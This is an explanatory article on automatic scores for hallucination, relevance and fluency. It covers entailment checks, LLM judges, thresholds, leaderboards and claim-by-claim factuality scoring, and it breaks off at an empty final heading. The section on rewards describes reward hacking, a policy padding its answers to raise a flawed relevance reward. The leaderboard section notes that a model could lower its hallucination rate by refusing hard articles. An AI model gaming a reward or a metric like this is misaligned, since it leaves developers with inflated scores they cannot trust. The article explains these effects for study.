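# Automatic scores for hallucination, relevance and fluency in language model outputs

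## What do hallucination, relevance and fluency mean, and what is an automatic score?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which token, or short piece of text, is likely to come next. Such models now produce far more answers and summaries than people could check by hand, so developers use programs, and often other language models, to grade them. An automatic score is the number that such a grader returns. Three common scores measure hallucination, relevance and fluency. Hallucination is content in an output that is false or that its source does not support. Relevance is how far the output addresses the question asked. Fluency is how well the sentences are written, whether or not they are true or relevant.

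An output can fail on any one of these and pass on the other two. Suppose somebody asks why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. (The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go once round the Earth.) Here are three invented answers:

- "The Moon does not rotate, so the side that faced us when it formed has faced us ever since." This is fluent and relevant, and it is false.
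- "The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and its gravity is the main cause of the tides." This is fluent and true, and it does not answer the question.
- "Because Moon it turn one time on axis in same time what one orbit is take, so side same always to Earth." This is true and relevant, and it is garbled.

All three might get the same middling overall grade, although each needs a different fix. Real outputs can also do well on one quality and badly on another. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts grade summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. One summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover averaged 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for factual agreement with the article. Another, in which the incident was caught on "camera camera camera", averaged 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for agreement.

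### False, or unsupported by the source

Hallucination is the hardest of the three properties to define, because a text can be wrong by two different standards. Faithfulness is agreement with a text the model was given, such as an article to summarise. Factuality is agreement with the world, which a checker has to establish from outside evidence. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, show the difference with an article that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that copies "1988" is faithful but not factual, while one that corrects the title to "1989" is factual but not faithful. A summary that names the wrong football team for her boyfriend, whose team the article doesn't mention, is neither.

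Which standard matters depends on the task. A summary of a contract should report what the contract contains, including its mistakes, whereas a chatbot asked for a date should give the right one. People disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is missing from its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found a summary that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. They were prepared to accept such additions if they improved the summary. However, over 90% of the material that systems of the time added from outside the article was wrong, so few additions would have been acceptable.

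Whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify the reference that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and which source to follow when sources conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference.

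This definition leaves two issues open for anyone building a score. First, Liu and colleagues do not automatically count a claim as a hallucination if the reference leaves its truth unknown, whereas in summarisation an unsupported claim usually counts as one. Second, "at least one false claim" puts a page with a single error in the same class as a page of inventions, so a graded score has to count or weight the claims.

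Much of the literature uses another pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, which are more confusing because their meanings vary between papers. Maynez and colleagues introduced them for summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. Chatbots often answer without a document, so later authors had to choose what to compare the output with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's training data as the standard for extrinsic hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) allows either the training data or external reality. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) associates "intrinsic" with internal inconsistency. The correct "2016" that the document does not mention is an extrinsic hallucination when the standard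 is the document, but not when it is external reality.

| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | A true "2016" that the article lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misrepresents material from the document | adds material from outside the document | extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | the input contradicts it or does not support it | inconsistent with the training data | intrinsic |
| Kalai and colleagues | contradicts the prompt | contradicts the training data or reality | neither |
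| *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* | internal inconsistency | unsupported external facts | depends on what has to support it |

Bang and colleagues also want to separate hallucination from factuality. In their view, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful because bad data and invented claims need different fixes, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and the answer misleads readers either way. Two benchmarks (standard tests) may therefore both report a "hallucination rate" while counting different events. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across such benchmarks partly compares definitions. Writers can avoid this problem by saying that a claim is false or that the source does not support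 it.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the term only for wrong answers that express no doubt, because nothing in them prompts the reader to check. They audited 91 papers from five leading conferences that had "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so. Kim and colleagues also separate two kinds of confident error that a single hallucination rate counts together. If rewording the question, or changing the instruction or the sampling settings, ever produces the right answer, the model can reach the fact but applied it badly. If nothing works,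 the fact is probably missing or out of reach.

### Two senses of relevance, and several of fluency

In question answering, relevance means that the answer addresses the question. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which describes a toolkit for grading systems that look up documents before they answer, uses this definition and deliberately excludes truth. An answer loses marks for being incomplete or padded but not for being wrong, so the answer about the non-rotating Moon would score well. In summarisation there may be no question, and relevance means selecting the important content of the source. A summary of a court ruling that dwells on the judge's career and omits the verdict has low relevance in this sense, even if every sentence is about the case.

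The two senses of relevance get mixed up in practice. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, includes a prompt for a language model to rate an answer's relevance, defined as "selection of important content from the question". That wording fits a summary of an article, but a question seldom holds much content to select, so the instruction is unclear and two graders may interpret it differently.

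Fluency has the same problem, though it looks simpler. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) compare three papers that report "fluency". One barely defines it, one defines it as correct grammar, and one defines it as correct grammar and logic. A grammatical sentence can still be clumsy or illogical, so the three results are not comparable. Belz and colleagues describe fluent text as text that flows and never makes the reader stop abruptly. They distinguish fluency from readability because a string of very short, repetitive sentences is easy to read but not fluent.

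Some evaluators have stopped measuring fluency. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) leaves it out because modern models are rarely disfluent, and Kim and colleagues treat current models as fluent by default. Omitting fluency is reasonable for finished models, because a fluency score can hardly distinguish their outputs, but it is less safe during training, which can change how a model writes.

### What a scorer compares, and what does the comparing

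Automatic scorers differ in what they compare the output with. The oldest kind uses a human reference, which is an answer or summary that a person wrote beforehand. This works when good answers resemble one another, but it penalises a good answer that differs from the reference. A scorer can instead compare the output with the source text the model was given. This suits checks of faithfulness, but it cannot detect errors in the source. To check factuality, a scorer can retrieve evidence from an encyclopaedia or the web, often after splitting the output into short checkable claims. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that such methods are very sensitive to the quality of the evidence.

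When there is no evidence to check an output against, a scorer can compare it with other samples from the same model. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for one co-author's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement suggests that the model is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is true. When they asked the same model how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five trials gave the same wrong number.

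Finally, a scorer can look at the output alone, which is usually enough for fluency. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, roughly fits this category, although Belz and colleagues count the language model as an outside standard. Their view is reasonable, since changing the model changes the score.

The other difference is the method of comparison. Word overlap, the simplest method, counts the words or phrases that two texts share. It takes little compute and anybody can reproduce it, but it ignores meaning. If "once" is changed to "twice" in the reference "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth", the sentence becomes false, yet 15 of its 16 words still match. A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to make one particular decision. The most important kind for hallucination is the entailment model, which classifies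 whether a text supports, contradicts or leaves open a given statement. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an output or choose the better of two. Its appeal is that it can grade almost anything somebody can describe, but the description then becomes part of the metric.

These choices combine freely. An LLM judge, for example, can work with a reference, a source, retrieved evidence or nothing at all. Qi and colleagues sort 105 methods for hallucination into reference-based, reference-free and LLM-based groups. This grouping is useful for finding a method, but it mixes what the output is compared with and what kind of tool scores it. Some scorers also use several tools in sequence. To score relevance, Es and colleagues have a language model write questions that the answer would fit, and then measure how close these are in meaning to the real question.

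### What people use scores for, and when a score is any good

Developers use scores in three main ways. They compare models by averaging a score over many outputs. They filter outputs, for instance by showing only the best-scoring of several answers or withholding any answer that scores below a threshold. They also use scores as rewards, which a model is trained to increase. This last use predates ChatGPT's release in 2022. Fabbri and colleagues collected 23 summarisation models from papers published from 2017 to 2019, and several of them had been trained with rewards based on ROUGE, a word-overlap score.

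How reliable a score must be depends on its use. Random errors tend to cancel in an average over thousands of outputs, so a noisy score can still rank two models correctly. They don't cancel when the score is used to filter individual outputs. A score used as a training reward must be the most reliable, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score, including outputs that the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

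An automatic score can lack reliability or validity, two terms from measurement theory. A score is reliable if it comes out the same when somebody repeats the measurement or changes an irrelevant detail. If an LLM judge gives an answer 4 out of 5 on one run and 2 on the next, the score is unreliable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports low consistency in the scores that LLM judges assign to the same material on different runs. A score is valid if it measures the property it is named after. A "relevance" score that only counts words is reliable, because the same answer always gets the same count, but it is not valid, because it doesn't measure relevance.

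Reliability is much easier to check than validity, since it takes only a second run. But a stable score is of little use unless it also separates good from bad, so Bang and colleagues require that results vary more between models than between repeated runs of one model. Checking validity requires an independent assessment of the property, usually from human judges, who must first agree on what its name means. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that the adoption of LLM judges has outpaced checks of their reliability and validity.

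### How a score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by grading its attempts. The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it produces several answers, which vary because it picks each token partly at random, according to its own probabilities. A scorer gives each answer a reward. In group-relative methods, the best known of which is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training program subtracts the average reward for that prompt from each answer's reward to get the answer's advantage. It then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, and repeats this over many prompts.

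Suppose four answers to the Moon question earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the raw advantages are +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. GRPO in its usual form also divides by the standard deviation, the typical spread within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The spread in the example is about 0.21, so the advantages become roughly +1.4, +0.5, −0.9 and −0.9.

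Only score differences within the group affect training. If all four answers are equally fluent and the scorer grades them equally, a fluency reward provides no training signal on that prompt. If the answers are equally good but an unreliable judge gives them 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the division turns these random differences into +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, which are as large as the differences in the first example. Such noise partly averages out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not.

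Most recipes add a brake, the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. What the policy maximises is then

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

The KL term is the average, over answers generated by the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

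The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but it doesn't ensure that the drift is an improvement. If the reward is the "relevance" score that counts words, the longest answers in every group score above average, so the policy learns to write longer answers. Their relevance may well fall while the reward rises. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. A KL penalty would slow the padding or stop it at some length, but the policy would still learn to pad.

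## How is an output checked for hallucination against a given source text?

Hallucination is easiest to score when the model has a text to work from, such as an article to summarise or some documents that a search has turned up. The scorer then has only faithfulness to check. The examples below use this invented notice:

> The council will close Mill Bridge to all traffic on 3 March. Engineers found cracks in two of its five piers. The repairs will cost £400,000 and should take six weeks. Buses will run along Station Road instead.

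### Word overlap and generated questions

The earliest scorers compared words. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. The false sentence "Engineers found cracks in five of its piers" takes all 8 of its words from the notice, 7 of them in the same order, while the true sentence "Two supports are damaged" shares only the word "two" with it.

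High overlap with the source can be a sign of hallucination. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) used HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote plausible but incorrect answers, to test detectors that run on an ordinary laptop. The wrong answers tended to overlap with the source more than the right ones did, so they treated high overlap as a warning. ROUGE-L then picked out the hallucinated answer in about 82% of random pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer, whereas treating high overlap as a sign of faithfulness would have been right in about 18%. On summaries, treating high overlap as a warning was right in 56% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The higher overlap of the wrong answers probably reflects how ChatGPT writes a wrong answer on request more than how models go wrong unprompted.

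Around 2020 researchers began to check facts one at a time by asking questions. Qi and colleagues list FEQA and QAGS among the early systems. The general method has four steps:

1. A program picks a checkable piece of the output, usually a name, a number or a noun phrase.
2. A language model writes a question to which that piece is the answer.
3. A second model answers the question from the source alone.
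4. The program compares the two answers, and the score is the average agreement over all the questions.

For the false sentence about the piers, the question might be "How many of the piers have cracks?" The answer is "five" from the output and "two" from the source, so the method detects the error and shows where it is. But a clumsy question or a misreading of the source can produce a mismatch when the output is correct, as can a crude comparison that treats "£400,000" and "four hundred thousand pounds" as different answers. The method also misses any error that no question covers. Qi and colleagues class FEQA and QAGS with the methods that compare words, and the later QAFactEval (2022) with those that compare meaning.

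### Entailment models, sentence by sentence

An entailment model checks a sentence from the output against the source in one step. It returns the probabilities that the source supports the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Faujdar and Kadvani credit Falke and colleagues (2019) with first using such models on summaries. The early results were poor because models trained on the standard entailment datasets did not transfer well to this task. Later models were also trained on fact-checking data.

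Most entailment models can handle only a few hundred words at once, so long sources need splitting. SummaC, a method from 2022, cuts the source into chunks and the output into sentences, and runs the model on every chunk-sentence pair. For each sentence it keeps the best result from any chunk, since one supporting passage is enough. A typical document in HaluEval's summarisation task has about 3,500 characters, which makes five chunks of up to 800, so checking a four-sentence summary takes 20 runs.

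Detectors are less accurate on long sources that haven't been split into chunks. Faujdar and Kadvani first gave their entailment model only the first 800 characters of each document, and it ranked 57% of random pairs of summaries correctly. With 1,600 characters it ranked 63% correctly, but with 3,200 it ranked only 58% correctly, because the text exceeded the length the model was set up for. Splitting the documents into chunks raised this to 68% with the same model, but took about twenty times as many runs. Many sentences that such a detector marks as unsupported may be supported by a part of the source that it never received.

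Splitting can cause the method to mark a supported sentence as unsupported when the evidence is spread across chunks. Suppose a summary of the notice contains "The bridge should reopen by the end of April." This follows from the closing date and the six weeks of repairs together. If those two facts fall into different chunks, neither chunk supports the sentence.

### How sentence verdicts become one score

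Let $p_j$ be the highest probability of support that any chunk gives to sentence $j$, in an output of $n$ sentences. Three rules for combining them are common:

$$\text{minimum} = \min_j p_j \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \qquad \text{share supported} = \frac{\#\{j : p_j \ge \tau\}}{n}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold above which a sentence counts as supported. The choice of rule can determine which of two summaries scores higher. Below are two summaries of the notice, with invented but plausible probabilities. The first three sentences of Summary A closely copy the notice, but the last one is wrong. Summary B rephrases everything and makes no mistakes.

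| Summary A | $p$ | Summary B | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge will close to all traffic on 3 March. | 0.98 | Drivers will need another route from 3 March. | 0.70 |
| Engineers found cracks in two piers. | 0.97 | Two of the bridge's supports are damaged. | 0.75 |
| The repairs will cost £400,000. | 0.98 | The work should be over by the end of April. | 0.60 |
| Buses will stop running. | 0.03 | Bus passengers will go a different way. | 0.75 |

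| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 | A |
| Share supported, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 1.00 | B |
| Share supported, $\tau = 0.8$ | 0.75 | 0.00 | A |

Most readers would prefer B, since A gives bus passengers false information. A has the higher mean score because its three near-copies outweigh one serious error. Raising the threshold to 0.8 is meant to make the check stricter about hallucination, but here it penalizes only the paraphrases.

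The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one doubtful sentence can lower it as much as ten. It also tends to fall as outputs get longer, even when they contain no errors. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of supported sentences, independently of one another, an error-free summary of 5 sentences has a 10% chance of containing a rejected one, and an error-free summary of 20 sentences has a 33% chance. In contrast, a single error lowers the mean and the share supported less in a longer output. One error in 4 sentences gives a share of 75%, but adding 16 supported sentences raises it to 95%.

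Faujdar and Kadvani compared the minimum and the mean on the same summaries. The mean ranked 68% of pairs correctly and the minimum 63%. The minimum had a higher F1 (0.648 against 0.623), which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The higher F1 is weak evidence for the minimum, because about half the summaries were hallucinated, and flagging every summary would have given an F1 of about 0.66.

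The basic form of SummaC also subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of support, so a sentence that the source contradicts scores lower than one that the source merely doesn't mention. Faujdar and Kadvani used the probability of support alone, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Dedicated classifiers and LLM judges

A classifier trained for this one task scores the whole output at once, so users don't have to choose a rule for weighing individual sentences. The best-known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, HHEM is a small language model that its developers trained first on entailment data and then on summaries. It takes the source and the output together and returns a number from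 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent with the source). Vectara recommends 0.5 as the threshold. The model learned from its training examples how much weight to give one bad sentence in a long summary, and a user can't look up or change that weight. The score also comes without an explanation, so a reader who doubts a 0.3 has to search the summary for the error.

LLM judges can supply the reason. The developer writes a prompt with the source, the output and a definition of hallucination, and asks for a verdict and the passage at fault. The reason makes the verdict easier to check, although it is itself generated text and can be wrong. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, has the judge split the output into claims and decide on each one:

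$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{hallucination score} = 1 - \text{faithfulness}$$

This applies the share-supported rule to claims instead of sentences. Checking each claim separately helps when the source supports only one of the two claims in a sentence like "The repairs will cost £400,000 and take six months".

A judge can also work from examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, which shows the judge hallucinations that people have already marked in other models' summaries of the same article. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents before answering.) FaithJudge agreed with human judgments notably more often than existing automatic methods did. People must first label outputs for every article, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than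 a live system that constantly receives new documents.

The newest kind of judge, the "decision model", gives no reason for its verdict, which makes it faster. It chooses between fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with OpenAI's general model gpt-6-sol. Checking 2,675 responses against their sources cost $10.97 with gpt-6-sol and $0.09 with pplx, the cheapest decision model. Each check took about 2 seconds with gpt-6-sol and a third of a second with pplx.

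### True additions and justified inferences

A summary of the notice might add, correctly, that Mill Bridge dates from 1887. Vectara's prompt for summaries forbids such additions: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Liu, Xue and colleagues count anything the source doesn't support as a hallucination, including true additions like this one. *HalluScan*, however, tells its judge to assess claims against the context "and general knowledge", while its formula depends on whether the context supports them. A judge that can confirm the bridge's age from general knowledge could reasonably pass or fail the addition. Anyone writing a judge prompt should specify in it how to treat such additions, perhaps with a separate label for those that are true and harmless.

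It is harder to set a rule for inference. A reader can calculate from the notice that the work should be over by the end of April. It is a fair guess from the cracks that the bridge was unsafe, and speculation that the council had neglected it. Someone has to decide how much inference to allow, and banning all of it is awkward because every summary that rephrases its source infers a little. Entailment models are usually trained to accept what a reader would reasonably conclude, which is a looser standard than Vectara's instruction, so a summary can break the prompt's rule and still pass the detector.

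### Where to put the threshold

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold. A stricter one misses fewer hallucinations and raises more false alarms. If $p$ is the probability that an output is hallucinated, flagging it is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $c_{\text{alarm}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed hallucination. The customary 0.5 is right when the two cost the same. If a miss is nine times as bad, as it might be in a hospital, the threshold for flagging should be 0.1, and a user of HHEM, whose scale runs the other way, would reject everything below 0.9.

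This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Liu, Xue and colleagues found that those of the decision models are overconfident, and those of the GPT-6 models more so. A threshold of 0.5 also means different things for different judges. They tested the models on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data that people have checked against the sources. Three judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated responses caught and the share of clean ones passed:

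| Judge | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

If 50 of 1,000 summaries contained a hallucination, gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of them at these error rates, but it would also flag about 274 clean summaries, so roughly one flag in seven would be right. pplx would catch 34 and wrongly flag about 30 clean ones. A law firm that rereads every flagged document might want gpt-6-sol, while a website that silently deletes flagged answers would be better off with pplx.

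### Leaderboards and detectors in 2026

Results on RAGTruth give a fair picture of current detectors. Averaged over responses with and without hallucinations, the best of the six models that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested misclassified about one response in six, and the weakest, gpt-6-luna, was right only 64% of the time. Combining cheap models helps somewhat. When the strongest decision model passed its least confident cases to two others, accuracy rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the study's five types of hallucination, and the combination matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1 to 3% of its cost. The gain is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose how many cases to pass on using the same items they tested on.

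The leaderboards rank the models that write the summaries. On Vectara's leaderboard, each model summarises every article in a private collection, and a commercial version of HHEM scores each summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara rebuilt the leaderboard in late 2025 because the top models' scores had become close together. The collection grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

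This rate covers only the articles a model summarised, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the hard ones. Vectara therefore also publishes the answer rate, and includes in its top 25 only models that answer at least 95% of the time. Refusals can still lower the rate somewhat within that limit. A model with a hallucination rate of 3.3% and an answer rate of 95% would have had a rate of about 8% if it had also summarised the refused articles and got them all wrong.

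At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, surprisingly had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. More capable models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, then brand new, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Models trained to reason may have higher rates because they draw more conclusions from an article, which the prompt forbids, or because they make more mistakes in long texts. The rate can't show which explanation is right, because HHEM scores come without reasons. Vectara also runs a second leaderboard, based on FaithJudge.

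Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses LLM judges and adds a test of relevance. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*, it launched in 2024 with 1,719 examples, and three models from different companies judged whether each response addressed the request and was fully supported by the document. The second version has newer judges. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores on this version of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A response can fail by not answering the request, so Gemini 3 Pro's score does not mean that it hallucinated in the other 31% of its responses. That 31% is also not directly comparable with its 14% hallucination rate on Vectara's summaries, because the tasks differ.

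### The score as a gate

All these scores let good work make up for a hallucination somewhere else, at least across a set of outputs. In some professions one invention can ruin a whole document. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, found in its studies with legal professionals that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs they preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore uses the hallucination check as a gate. AI agents carry out 120 private legal tasks, such as reviewing the contracts in a company acquisition, and three LLM judges mark each deliverable against a list of criteria. The judges are GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. The score is

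$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} g_t\, q_t$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $q_t$ is the share of judges who found that task $t$ met every criterion, and $g_t$ is 0 if the deliverable contains a material hallucination and 1 otherwise. "Material" means that it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor errors, which are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, appear in a separate count and cost nothing. This is the minimum rule with an exemption for small mistakes, and a good deal depends on where the judges draw the line between the two.

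| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the published top 15, but came tenth. The gate probably zeroed many of its tasks, though we can't tell how many from its average of 1.68 hallucinations per task, since one document may contain several. The leader, Astra for Law, also scored low, but nearly all of its lost credit comes from the rule that a deliverable must meet every criterion. It averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so the gate can have zeroed at most about 3% of its tasks. The rule was already severe in the first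 version of the benchmark, which had no gate. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the best model passed 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models completed none.

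## How is hallucination scored when there is no source text?

When somebody asks a chatbot who Mary Anning was, there is usually no document to check the answer against. The scorer then has to test factuality, which takes evidence about the world. It could ask another language model to judge the answer from memory, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider this inadequate for long answers because even the best models hallucinate when they judge. Most scorers therefore split the answer into claims and look each one up. Others use no outside evidence and measure how much a model's answers to the same question disagree.

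### Checking an answer claim by claim

Here is an invented answer to the question about Anning:

> Mary Anning was an inspiring English fossil collector. She was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. In 1823 she found the first complete skeleton of a plesiosaur. She deserves to be better known. She died in London in 1847.

Anning died in Lyme Regis, so the last sentence gets the place wrong and the year right. The other facts are correct. A claim-based scorer works through the answer as follows:

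1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. "She died in London in 1847" becomes "Mary Anning died in London in 1847".
2. The model drops whatever nobody could check, which here means "inspiring" and "deserves to be better known".
3. A search retrieves evidence for each remaining claim.
4. A model reads the evidence and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.
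5. A program computes the factual precision.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Mary Anning was an English fossil collector. | supported |
| Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. | supported |
| Mary Anning found the first complete plesiosaur skeleton in 1823. | supported |
| Mary Anning died in London in 1847. | unsupported |

If $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of claims checked, then

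$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{F}{T} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

Some papers report the remainder, here 25%, as the hallucination rate. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) does this for long answers. One OpenAI model extracts the claims, and a smaller one checks each claim against the ten best-matching 100-word passages.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore (2023) established this approach with biographies. It splits an answer into "atomic facts" and checks them against the person's Wikipedia article. A single article is quick to search and fairly trustworthy. But a true claim missing from the article counts as an error, and the method can't score answers about people without one.

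SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google, so the method can be applied to almost any topic. It also rewrites each claim to stand alone and leaves out claims that are irrelevant to the question. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a search query for the claim, looks at the results, and writes another query based on what it found. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

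VeriScore (2024) also searches the web, but it counts only claims that evidence could settle. A scorer that kept the two opinions praising Anning would probably find no support for either, and precision would fall from 3 out of 4 to 3 out of 6. Counting such claims in a long answer full of advice or interpretation would lower precision even more.

| Method | Evidence | Claims it counts |
|---|---|---|
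| FActScore | Wikipedia | all |
| SAFE | Google results | those relevant to the question |
| VeriScore | Google results | those that evidence could settle |

### How the size of a claim changes the score

None of these methods has a natural way to decide what counts as one claim. "Mary Anning died in London in 1847" can count as a single false claim, or as two claims, a false one about the place and a true one about the year.

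| How the model splits the answer | Last sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Last sentence in two | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Every sentence in two | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 (88%) |

The hallucination rate has halved, from 25% to 12.5%, although the answer has not changed. Finer splitting can also lower the score. Suppose the last sentence were "She taught geology at Oxford from 1830 to 1835", which is entirely false. With one claim per sentence, the precision is again 75%. With finer splitting, the sentence yields four false claims (the subject, the university and the two dates) and the rest of the answer yields six true ones, so the precision drops to 60%.

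Precision scores of 80% from one extractor and 85% from another don't show which model is more accurate. Using the same extractor for every model helps but doesn't remove the problem entirely, because models differ in how much information they put in a sentence.

### What else can go wrong

Splitting a sentence into claims can lose meaning as well as change the count. "The same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because the Moon is smaller than the Earth" contains two true claims and a false explanation. If the extractor drops the "because", the sentence gets a perfect score. Extractors can also drop a hedge, turning "she may have died in London" into "she died in London".

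The filter for uncheckable claims affects both $F$ and $T$. It might keep "Anning's finds changed how geologists thought about extinction" as a historical claim or remove it as an opinion. A lenient filter leaves claims on the list that no search will confirm, while a strict one may remove errors along with opinions.

Retrieval causes a different kind of mistake. Fan and colleagues point out that the search service SAFE uses returns snippets, the few lines that appear under a search result, not full pages. The evidence for a claim may be in a table or footnote further down the page, in which case SAFE marks a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim. Relying on snippets matters little for well-known facts, which many pages state in their first lines, but much more for technical details.

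The label "unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which the search found nothing. A reader who sees a hallucination rate of 25% will probably assume that a quarter of the claims are false, when some may be true but obscure.

Such mistakes matter most when models rarely hallucinate. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, the question set that SAFE's developers published with it. A checker that wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred would give the same 1% to a model that made no errors. At that level, it is hard to tell from the benchmark whether a new model has improved.

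### Why recall is harder

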